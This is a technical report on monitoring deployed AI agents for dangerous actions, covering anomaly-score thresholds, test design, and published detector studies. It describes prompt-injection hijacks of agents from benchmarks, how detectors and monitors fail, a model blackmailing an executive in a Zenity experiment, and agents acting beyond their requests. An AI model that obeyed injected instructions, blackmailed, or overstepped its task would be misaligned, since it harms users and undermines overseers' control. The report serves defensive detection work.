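Quantiles and ranks can't go beyond the scores that the company has already seen. Extreme-value theory extrapolates from the highest ones, much as an engineer estimates how high a dike must be to withstand a flood that nobody has recorded. Under fairly weak conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

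P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + γx ÷ σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ measures how far typical values lie above t, and the shape γ measures how slowly the tail thins out. A positive γ means the tail is thick and very high values are fairly common, while a negative γ means the tail has an upper limit.

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use this curve to calculate the threshold that new values should exceed with a chosen probability q, called the risk:

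z_q = t + (σ ÷ γ) × ((qn ÷ Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of values observed so far and Nₜ is the number above t. Their procedure for live data, SPOT, works as follows:

1. The program collects about 1,000 values, sets t at a high quantile, fits γ and σ to the excesses over t, and calculates z_q.
2. If a new value is above z_q, the program raises an alert and leaves the value out of the model.
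3. If the value is between t and z_q, the program adds its excess to the others, fits the curve again and updates z_q.
4. If the value is t or lower, the program only adds 1 to n.

Leaving alerts out of the model limits masking, and the program has to store only the excesses. A second version, DSPOT, first subtracts the average of recent normal values so that the threshold follows slow changes. DSPOT could therefore miss a gradual rise in the number of records the agent reads.

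Starting with 1,000 values doesn't make the threshold reliable. The table below shows the range in which the estimate of γ would usually fall, assuming that σ is 1 and the true γ is 0.1. It uses support sessions scored by surprisal, with a risk of 0.008% and t at the 95th percentile (1.2 nats).

| Clean sessions | Sessions above t | Estimated γ | Threshold in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 5 to 32 |
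| 10,000 | 500 | 0 to 0.2 | 7.6 to 14.3 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 9.3 to 11.3 |

The correct threshold is 10.2, and session A scores 14.4 against the support baseline. With 1,000 clean sessions, the company could easily miss it. With 10,000, it would probably catch it. (The ranges would be somewhat narrower if σ were estimated too, because errors in the two estimates partly cancel out.)

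A low t brings ordinary values into the fit and biases it, while a high t leaves too few values to fit (Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet, 2021, *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-Tailed Time Series*). Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet used counts of how often Twitter users mentioned a company's stock to compare the predicted and actual proportions of values beyond various points in the tail. SPOT's predictions were off by an average of 1.0 percentage points and DSPOT's by 1.1, compared with 0.4 for a neural network that modelled the body and tails of the distribution together. These are averages over many points, so they don't give the error at a risk as low as 0.008%, but they show that the actual risk can differ from the one set.

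*Beyond Static Thresholds* (Nguyen, El Malki and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value thresholds to detect floods of connection requests to a mobile base station. It recommends a risk, the chance that a normal count exceeds the threshold, between 0.001% and 0.1%. Because the program counts requests every second, the count alone would cause a false alarm about every 28 hours at the low end and every 17 minutes at the high end. To reduce false alarms, the program raises an alert only if the share of completed connections is also unusually low. A second stage then separates attacks from legitimate surges in demand. Precision and recall were both above 93%, but the attacks were simulated on top of real traffic.

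The company could also require two signals before raising an alert. If the signals were independent and each had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, together they would have a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Precision would then be about 45%. But real signals are rarely independent. For example, a ticket about a large family account would probably produce both an unusual record count and an unusually long session.

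### Tails with several modes

Siffer and colleagues designed their method for a single measurement whose distribution has one peak. If the company applied it to the record counts of all sessions, the highest 5% would consist of exports and audits. Sessions A and B would fall below t or only slightly above it, so they would never cause an alert.

The tail also has two modes, exports and audits. A session that reads 5,000 records is far too large for an export and far too small for an audit, but the Pareto curve falls steadily and can't represent the gap between them. Any upper threshold that lets most audits through also lets this session through.

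Applying the method to surprisal solves most of this problem, because a session in a gap then gets a high score. But the 100 monthly audits still form a cluster that starts at 5.9 nats. To fit a smooth curve, the company would have to set t at about 5.9 nats, leaving only 150 harmless sessions a month above it, instead of the 5,000 above the 95th percentile.

*Tracking clusters and anomalies in evolving data streams* describes a method that models normal behaviour as a mixture of clusters, with the number of clusters determined from the data, and treats anomalies as the extremes of that mixture. The company already knows its main tasks, so it could more easily fit a separate tail to each task.

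### How much clean data each method needs

The figures below are for a false-positive rate of 0.008% across all sessions.

| Method | Clean sessions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantile | About 125,000 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Daily alert budget | None | None |
| Expected cost | Enough to estimate probabilities, plus many dangerous sessions | Probably years |
| Conformal p-values | At least 12,499, or about 125,000 for a stable rate | 4 days, or 5 to 6 weeks |
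| Extreme-value threshold | 1,000 to start, or about 100,000 for a stable threshold | 7 hours, or a month |

Ranking sessions can take much less data than setting a threshold. Naagarajan and Streif found that their activation score ranked runs almost as well with five trusted runs as with 21. Neither five nor 21 runs is nearly enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 1%, let alone 0.008%.

The company could reasonably begin with a daily budget and use the reviewed sessions to build a clean set. It should include a random sample of ordinary sessions in the reviews, because a clean set of only high-scoring sessions would put the threshold too high.

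### Weighting by consequence

The expected-cost rule also changes the order in which reviewers should open alerts. The next table assumes the company has estimated from past reviews how often each kind of action is dangerous.

| Action | How unusual | Chance of danger | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 63 customer records for one ticket | Very | 5% | £2,000 | £100 |
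| Deleting the production database | Mildly | 0.5% | £1,000,000 | £5,000 |
| Deleting a test database | Mildly | 0.5% | £500 | £2.50 |

The read ranks first by anomaly score, but the deletion of the production database ranks first by expected loss. Its expected loss is 50 times the next highest, so the order would stay the same even if the estimates had large errors. Reviewing the deletion of the test database isn't worth the £10 it would cost.

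Under the same rule, the company would review a deletion of the production database if it had even a 1-in-100,000 chance of being dangerous. Almost any such deletion would meet this standard, even one that looked normal. The company should therefore require approval for every one before it runs, since a review afterwards can't undo the loss. It doesn't need an anomaly detector to do this.

Some teams might prefer to multiply the anomaly score by a severity from 1 to 5. This is easy but can go wrong with surprisal, which is negative for very ordinary actions. An ordinary deletion with a surprisal of −0.7 and a severity of 5 would score −3.5, below an ordinary read. Multiplying the loss by a probability avoids this problem.

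Weights based only on the tool's name are also too crude, because the support agent sends far more emails than reviewers can check. The weight should depend on the recipient and the contents, so that an email sending a password to an outside address ranks far above a reply to a customer.

### Separate thresholds

Like separate baselines, separate thresholds for each task keep broad and rare kinds of normal work from causing most of the false alerts. Tasks can differ even within one data set. In the larger one used by Naagarajan and Streif, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones on airline tasks (an AUROC of 0.740 for length) but slightly shorter on retail tasks (0.456), so a length threshold that worked for airline tasks would be useless for retail tasks.

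Separate thresholds for each class of action may also make sense. The company could accept a false-positive rate of 1% on changes to customers' bank details, where an error is expensive, and only 0.001% on ordinary reads. Since reads far outnumber changes, this need not increase the total number of alerts.

Setting more thresholds requires more data. Suppose the company uses fixed quantiles, wants ten clean sessions beyond each threshold, and will accept eight false alerts a month in total. With one threshold, it needs 1.25 months of clean sessions, because eight clean sessions a month exceed the threshold. If it divides the eight false alerts equally among three tasks, each threshold produces 2.7 a month and takes 3.75 months to set. With 15 thresholds, one for each combination of three tasks and five tools, it needs almost 19 months. Thresholds for common and rare tasks take the same time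 to set, because a rare task can have a higher false-positive rate and still produce the same number of false alerts. For audits, 2.7 false alerts a month is a false-positive rate of 2.7%.

These calculations assume that normal behaviour stays the same for 19 months, which is unlikely. Naagarajan and Streif warn that their reference doesn't transfer well between domains and stops being valid when the agent changes, so each deployment needs its own calibration and regular checks. The company would do better to start with separate thresholds for support, exports and audits, and add a threshold for a particular class of action only where the possible loss justifies the wait.

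## Testing the detector before relying on it

The company now has a baseline, a score and a threshold, but it doesn't know how well they will work on next month's sessions. It needs to run its own test, because published results are a poor guide. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that mixed harmless and harmful cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, compared with 0.01% in the company's log. None of the eleven varied that share, and six included no test on data from another source.

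### A test procedure

The steps below draw on the recommendations of Abbasi and colleagues, adapted to the company's log.

1. **Split by time.** Fit the baseline on one month of sessions, set the threshold on the next six weeks, and test on the month after that.
2. **Fix the threshold** before anyone looks at the test month.
3. **State the prevalence.** Measure recall and the false-positive rate, then calculate precision at 0.01% and at a few other values, since nobody knows the true prevalence exactly.
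4. **Include hard negatives**, which are harmless sessions that look dangerous, such as the approved database move or a password backup.
5. **Hold out tools and tasks.** Repeat the test with one tool missing from the training data, then with one task missing.
6. **Report results for each mode**, as well as for all sessions together.
7. **Test on a second source**, such as another department's agent or a public benchmark.

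A random split would be easier than a split by time, but it wouldn't test how well the detector handles future sessions. If the company shuffled its sessions, hundreds of tickets about a single billing error would end up on both sides of the split, and the baseline would already include a tool that arrived in the final week. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this temporal bias, and argues that any claim about future performance requires a split that keeps sessions in time order. It also warns against spatial bias, a ratio of harmful to harmless cases that no real deployment would have.

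The company will have to plant most of the dangerous sessions itself, and it should plant them only in the test month. *How to spot outliers* (2026), which describes a detector for errors in financial risk data, also kept its training period free of planted errors and never gave the detector the labels for those errors.

A team has to set the detector's threshold on earlier data because it won't have labels for tuning after deployment. A team that picks the best threshold for each test set reports results that no user could reproduce. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own prompt-attack detector, avoids this by applying one threshold to 16 benchmarks. But the developer chose that threshold on held-out parts of the same benchmarks and allowed a false-positive rate of up to 1%. At a 1% rate, the company would get 1,000 false alerts a month.

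A detector can score much lower on tasks that were held out of its training data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tested a classifier that used only data about each call, such as the tool's name. Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random split and 0.640 with held-out tasks. Different tasks used different tools, so the classifier had learned which tools went with which tasks. The drop was smaller, from 0.992 to 0.891, with the content of the calls as input.

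Overall figures can also hide the fact that a detector fails completely on one kind of session. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% might flag one in 1,000 sessions of every kind, or it might flag all 100 of the month's audits and nothing else.

### Two benchmarks of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues ran their experiments on two public benchmarks of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

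For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used one language model to write 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They include 5,536 sessions with a successful attack, 1,500 with an attack that the agent resists, 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions, and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless but look suspicious. In a typical hard negative, the user asks the agent to forward a document to an audit address at their own company, and the text mentions a $5,000 transfer. When the same model checked the finished sessions, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because they looked malicious, so a language model's opinion is a poor substitute for a correct label.

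The pair also trained a simple classifier on six surface features, including whether the agent contacted an outside address. It caught 55.4% of attacks overall, but the rate varied widely by attack type.

| Type of session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Full hijack (every step after the injection serves the attacker) | 88.0% |
| Partial hijack (one or two steps do, then the agent recovers) | 8.2% |
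| Delayed hijack (one step does, after more normal work) | 23.1% |
| Failed attack | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | 11.6% |
| Ordinary harmless session | 10.5% |

A detector can also score well on AgentDrift without recognising attacks. Of the injected texts, 28.9% contain a fictional address at ext-audit.com. In four of the five domains, most of the fictional users appear in only one type of session. A program that guessed the session type by looking up the user in the training data reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common type. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured these flaws themselves and recommend masking names and addresses in any test.

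AgentDojo, the other benchmark, contains 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated workplaces. Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs of five real language models doing its office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. After dropping runs with fewer than two tool calls, they had 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded and 392 harmless ones.

### Rare attacks and harmless look-alikes

Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. The behaviour model is a logistic regression on ten features, such as session length and the share of calls that change or send something. The combined model adds how many times each tool was called, and the sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tools in order. The word model scores the words in the full log, including arguments and results.

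The last column applies the precision formula from the previous section to the company's prevalence.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.03% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.04% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.15% |
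| Word model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | Unknown |

When attacks made up 2% of the data, the combined model raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, despite its AUROC of 0.879. The word model flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would give the company about 400 false alerts a month.

The choice of harmless sessions affected precision as much as the share of attacks did. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The table's figure of 7.6% is for a mix in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. A supplier with that mix could raise its advertised precision by about half, from 7.6% to 11.7%,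 by leaving the hard negatives out of its test.

Most of the company's harmless sessions are routine, so hard negatives should make up far less than 27% of its own mix. The company can collect several hundred hard negatives for the test, measure the detector's false-positive rate on them separately, and weight that rate by how often they occur in the log.

### Tools missing from the training data

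Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool found in the harmless training sessions. To lower it, they hid randomly selected tool names at test time and left everything else unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
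| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% |

Without dropout, the best of the three models became the worst when coverage fell to somewhere between 78% and 48%, with roughly half the tools new. The company could lower coverage that far by renaming tools, without changing what its agent does. In the five-step ticket session, the agent calls each tool once, so renaming one tool would lower coverage for such sessions to 80%, and renaming three would lower it to 40%.

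The reversal comes from inputs that the models never received in training. The combined model adds up weighted behaviour features and weighted tool counts. If it recognises none of the tools, every tool count is zero and only the behaviour features affect the ranking. Training fitted the weights of those features to work together with the tool counts, and on their own they rank sessions worse than the behaviour model's weights do.

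The constant amount also raises scores. When the team held out a whole domain with all its tools, this amount multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven relative to a session with average tool counts. Many more harmless sessions then passed the threshold.

The sequence model represents each tool as a list of numbers learned in training and reserves one list for unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned how to use that list.

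Dropout fixes this by hiding some of the inputs during training. For the sequence model, the team replaced each tool name with the "unknown" marker 20% of the time. For the combined model, they added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero. In the tests that held out whole domains, the ordinary sequence model had fallen from above the combined model to below it in four of five domains, but with dropout this happened in none. The combined model with dropout nearly tied with the behaviour model, which is about the best it could do without tool information.

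Dropout has little downside, so the company should use it in any trained detector that takes tool names as input. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of unknown tools. In the table, the repaired sequence model still ranks sessions less well than the behaviour model when all the tools are unknown.

Holding out tasks alone made no clear difference to AUROC on AgentDrift. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so the held-out tasks introduced no new tools. This result is therefore consistent with the drop from 0.898 to 0.640.

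A detector's threshold can fail in a new domain even when its ranking remains accurate. The team also built its own version of *DriftNet* (2026), a detector that represents each step as a text embedding and so treats a new tool name like any other text. On held-out domains, this version's AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959. But with the threshold set in training, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

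Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain only partly helped. It lowered the combined model's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, but when 2% of the sessions were attacks, the sequence model's recall fell to 12–27%. Resetting the threshold can make the number of alerts manageable again, but it can't improve how the model ranks the sessions.

### Results on a second source

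In the hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. For comparison, they also trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on other AgentDojo tasks. They also compared AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The monitor receives the user's request and the agent's calls but not their results, so its input never includes the injected text. They didn't train it on either benchmark, and they ran it with two different language models.

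| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 (no training) | – |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 (no training) | – |

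Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. A score near 0.5 could also mean that the features contain no useful information about AgentDojo. The last column makes this implausible for the sequence, embedding and word models, because the same designs did well when trained on AgentDojo. The behaviour model was fairly weak whichever dataset it was trained on.

The word model's results suggest what went wrong. Five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and in none of the harmless runs, so a search for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. They also occur in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the search finds injections whether or not the agent obeyed them. In AgentDrift, the word model relied on different accidental cues, such as the token "2026", which appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacks.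 The company can check its own test with a word model. If counting words separates the planted sessions from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, the planted text probably gives them away.

AlignmentCheck ranked the AgentDojo runs well, but its alerts were less useful. With Llama, its own decision rule flagged 90.0% of successful attacks and 17.3% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of successful attacks and 3.8% of harmless runs, which raises precision to 32% at the same attack rate. That estimate is based on only 392 harmless runs, so the true figure could plausibly be between 20% and 59%. On AgentDrift, precision was 7.3% with Llama and 5.4% with Claude, so most alerts would be false with either model. Even a false-positive rate of 3.8% would give the company about 3,800 false alerts a month.

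The monitor may have succeeded partly because Meta used AgentDojo to evaluate it, which could have influenced the wording of its instructions. The study also covers only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. AgentDrift is synthetic, and the two benchmarks differ in tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so the results don't show which difference caused the trained detectors to fail. The combined model consistently did worse than the behaviour model on AgentDrift, but not when the team held out parts of AgentDojo in turn.

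The sessions were also all finished before the audit, so recall counts the attacks a reviewer would learn about afterwards and does not show how many the company could have stopped. The attackers in the study did not try to avoid detection, but others might, so it is unsafe to rely on features whose values an attacker can set.

Other tests on data from new sources have found smaller losses. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers of malicious prompts on all but one of a group of data sets and tested them on the one left out. The AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same data sets. This test changed only the source of the prompts, while the AgentDojo test also changed the tools and tasks.

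A company that buys a detector should ask what it was trained on, because a test source that seems new may already be in its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared the published training data of one released prompt-injection detector with the benchmark cited as evidence of its good performance, and found that they overlapped.

### Detectors that read the model's internals

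A detector might transfer better if it used the agent's internal state instead of its tool calls. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* describes three attempts to predict misbehaviour from a language model's activations. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that each customer needs a detector built for its own agent, but the failures it reports are those of its own detectors.

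In one experiment, researchers compared the activations of a normal model with those of a copy trained to misbehave. A detector based on the difference separated the two models perfectly on held-out prompts. But it gave no warning when the researchers forced the normal model to begin a harmful answer or pressured it to misbehave during a task. The detector had learned to identify which model was running, and that didn't change when the normal model behaved badly.

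In another experiment, the researchers started 500 harmful answers to medical, legal and security questions and let a normal model continue them. A classifier read the activations when the model took over and predicted whether the model would continue the harmful answer or correct itself. Always predicting a correction would have been right about 76% of the time, and the classifier did about five percentage points better, with an AUROC of 0.80. The activations also revealed the subject of the question almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.999). When the researchers trained the classifier on one subject and tested it on another, it had no predictive value in five of six combinations.

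The remaining experiment measured signs of emotion in a model that had a chance to blackmail an executive. Activations associated with desperation rose as the story escalated, and artificially increasing them raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 20%. But an equally large random change to the activations raised the rate to about 17%, and changes associated with unrelated topics such as geography had a similar effect. Desperation was therefore a doubtful explanation for the blackmail.

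Zenity Labs concludes that detection is possible before an agent acts, but only on data similar to the training data. The company would therefore need to test such a detector on its own agent's sessions, and on each task separately. AlignmentCheck, which judges an agent's actions against its instructions, did transfer to AgentDojo, so the conclusion may not apply to monitors of that kind.

### Planted dangers and real ones

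The company has ten dangerous sessions a month and most go undiscovered, so it has to plant examples to measure recall. Staff might copy an ordinary support session and raise its record count to 63, or have a test agent email a dummy password to an outside address. Advani also planted examples by inserting steps, some with nonsensical arguments, into good sessions.

Planting can leave marks that a real danger wouldn't have. If staff run all the planted sessions from one test account, a detector can find them by the account name. Zhao and colleagues propose five conditions for a planted fault:

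- It corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- A check that looks only for signs of editing can't find it easily.
- Apart from the fault, the altered runs remain statistically similar to the originals.
- Its label doesn't depend on any detector's output.
- People have confirmed that it is a real fault.

The team's own faults didn't meet all five conditions. The redirected file dependencies described earlier failed the check for signs of editing. In a second attempt, the team changed a value in a tool's arguments and recalculated the dependencies. This removed the signs of editing, but the team couldn't establish whether the new faults met the first three conditions, and people hadn't yet confirmed them. Suitable places to plant faults were also scarce. In 660 customer-service runs, the team could plant an out-of-date read in only 16 places, across six runs.

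Even a planted fault with no telltale marks may differ from natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace data errors to their cause, compared planted faults with ten real incidents. The two sets shared no types of fault. Nearly all the real ones were logic mistakes that produced no error message, while the planted ones included many structural faults.

| Model | Correct cause ranked first, planted faults | Correct cause ranked first, real incidents |
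|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |

The models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is weak evidence that planted faults can help in choosing between detectors. The success rates were very different, though, and in this case the two better models did worse on the planted faults. A company's recall on planted sessions may be higher or lower than its recall in real use.

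One way to make planted dangers more realistic is to copy real incidents. To test agents that investigate security breaches, *SIR-Bench* (2026) used 129 patterns from anonymised incident records to create 794 simulated attacks in cloud systems with ordinary background activity. The company could start with its own past incidents and those that other companies have published.

The company should also keep the planted cases that are hard to find. *How to spot outliers* left two of its eight kinds of error out of the tests on one data set because they looked the same as natural variation there. That makes sense for testing whether the software works as designed. But if a dangerous action looks like normal work, the company should count it as a miss, because the detector will miss it in practice.

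### Errors that nobody planted

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes that agents made on their own instead of planted ones. Groups of agents had to solve artificial escape rooms that combined mathematics or code with planning and tool use. A program had the correct answer to every step, so it could label each action without a human or a language model. The team ran 200 rooms with five language models and released 5,200 labelled sessions. Anyone can generate new rooms or run them with a newer model, which keeps the benchmark from going out of date.

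They tested 25 detectors on 17,180 of these actions. The table gives the best AUROC for each kind of training.

| Training data | Best AUROC | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 | A language model without examples |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 | A neural network that reads a graph of the actions |
| 5% of the anomalies labelled | 0.80 | Two neural-network methods, tied |
| All actions labelled | 0.88 | XGBoost, which combines many decision trees |

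The company has almost no labels, so the first two rows are closest to its situation. The detectors' performance also depended on the language model behind the agents. For one detector, the AUROC differed by nearly 0.38 between the models it did best and worst on. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several models, and the company should repeat its test whenever it changes the model behind its agent.

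These figures don't measure how well a detector would find dangerous actions. The anomalies are wrong answers and poor plans, and they make up 19.7% of the actions, almost 2,000 times the share of dangerous sessions in the company's log. Some of the mistakes were also very hard to detect. When an agent chose the wrong puzzle to work on next, the detectors had an average AUROC of only 0.51. The action looked like any other choice, and only someone who knew how the puzzles depended on one another could recognize the mistake.

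### How much a small test can prove

Suppose the company plants 30 dangerous sessions and the detector catches all of them. A detector with a 10% miss rate would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time, so the company can't confidently rule out a miss rate of almost 10%. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this, the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for trials with more than 30 patients in which no one has a particular side effect.

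| Test result | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 of 30 planted sessions caught | Miss rate of about 10% |
| 300 of 300 planted sessions caught | Miss rate of about 1% |
| 1,000 clean sessions, no alerts | False-positive rate of about 0.3% |
| 37,500 clean sessions, no alerts | False-positive rate of about 0.008% |

If the detector catches 24 of 30 dangerous actions in a test, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

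To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.008%, the level needed for 50% precision, the company needs about 37,500 clean sessions without a single alert, which its agents produce in 11 days. A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.008% would pass only 5% of the time, so the detector must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If there is one false alert, the company needs about 59,000 sessions instead.

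Nearly all of the 37,500 sessions are harmless, so the company can check for false alarms by running the detector on the ordinary log and reading only the sessions it flags. If the detector raises no alerts, the company has good evidence that false alarms are rare but also some evidence that recall is poor, because that many sessions should include about four dangerous ones.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. Of the 37,500 sessions, about 30,000 would be support sessions, 7,500 exports and 37 audits. If none of them triggered an alert, the upper limits on the false-alert rate would be 0.01% for support, 0.04% for exports and 8% for audits. The company would have to wait for many more audits to learn much about false alerts on them.

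The hard part of testing with planted sessions is getting independent trials. Thirty copies of session A with slightly different record counts would probably all succeed or all fail together, so catching all thirty would be little more evidence than catching one. SIR-Bench has the same problem in part, because its 794 simulations come from 129 patterns. A perfect score on it would suggest a miss rate below 0.4% if every simulation counted as independent, but only below 2.3% if each pattern counted once. Neither limit would apply to kinds of danger missing from the 129 patterns.

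## Reviewing alerts and updating the baseline

Even a detector that has passed its tests will raise mostly false alerts, so the company's reviewers will spend most of their time on harmless sessions. Their verdicts also help determine which sessions the detector will treat as normal in later months.

### A cheap pass and a careful reader

Splitting the review into two stages can reduce this work. A statistical pass scores every session and flags the unusual ones. A language model or a person then reads each flagged session and decides whether the task justified what the agent did. Reading all 100,000 sessions would be expensive, and scores alone can't show whether anyone authorised an action.

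Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, now in private preview, reviews sessions in stages. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, lightweight statistical and machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions, and a reasoning stage then gives a verdict on each with an explanation. A further stage examines individual tool calls and their arguments in cases that need a closer look.

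Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule, but the statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. A language model then reviews the exchange and classifies it as systematic scraping. It reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends steps such as limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

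This example is hypothetical, and Google's documentation gives no accuracy figures. An employee checking stock could make the same request, so judging it correctly requires knowing what the user is allowed to do. The analysis runs outside the live session to avoid slowing the agent. An application can use the finding to block later calls, but the user may already have the catalogue by then.

### How the errors combine

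If the statistical pass has recall R₁ and false-positive rate F₁, and the reader has R₂ and F₂ on the sessions that reach it, then:

- overall recall = R₁ × R₂
- overall false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

The reader never sees a dangerous action that the statistical pass misses, so overall recall can't exceed R₁, even if the reader is perfect (R₂ = 1).

The next table assumes a language model that recognises 90% of the dangerous sessions it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The strict pass has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The loose pass has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

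| Design | Sessions the model reads | Dangerous sessions found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pass alone | 0 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Strict pass, then model | 1,008 | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |
| Loose pass, then model | 5,009 | 8.6 | 250 | 3.3% |
| Model reads everything | 100,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Adding the model to the strict pass removes 95% of the false alerts but loses about one dangerous session a month. Loosening the pass makes up for that loss, but people then have five times as many false alerts to check.

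The 5% is probably too low. The harmless sessions that a statistical pass flags are unusual ones, like the approved database move, and a language model is more likely to misjudge those than a routine ticket. If it wrongly flagged 15% of them, the strict design would produce 150 false alerts and a precision of 4.6%.

The statistical pass misses the Friday mail to the former supplier because the mail looks routine. A language model with a list of current suppliers could recognise the problem immediately, but it never receives the mail. The company should therefore send some sessions to the model whatever their score, starting with those that send customer data outside the company.

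The reader also needs information about what is normal for the work it is judging. Databricks gave a language model low-severity security alerts of all kinds in a single prompt and had it select which ones analysts should see. The model forwarded half of them, which Databricks attributed to missing context, such as the usual false alarms from each source. Those were general security alerts, but agent logs present the same difficulty if the model isn't told which exports a department may request.

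### Results from deployed systems

Three companies have described how they monitor agents in use. Snowflake, a data platform company, tried its detector on its own staff's agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers a monitor for a model that its employees use. Salesforce's account comes from a conference talk by two of its security data scientists. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists the presenters as Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang. The Salesforce figures come from ai-era.pages.dev's *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a third party's summary of the talk's transcript.

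| System | What it covered | Reported result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, reviewed sample | 610 flagged sessions | 21 confirmed, 561 authorised, 28 unresolved | Verdicts after a review of requests, actions, authorisation and outcomes |
| Snowflake, daily use | About 18,000 sessions a day | Under 0.2% flagged | Flags, without verdicts |
| Salesforce | About 1.8 million prompts a day | Fewer than 30 alerts a day | Alerts to investigate, without verdicts |
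| OpenAI | A small set of replayed incidents | "Considerably more" caught than before | Misaligned actions, without a number |

All of these results are self-reported, and none includes recall. Only Snowflake's reviewed sample has enough data to calculate precision, which is 3.4% if none of the unresolved sessions was dangerous and 8.0% if all of them were. Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. The 21 confirmed cases include misuse by people, agents that did more than they were asked, and attempts that other controls blocked. Snowflake warns that these figures don't represent accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the sample.

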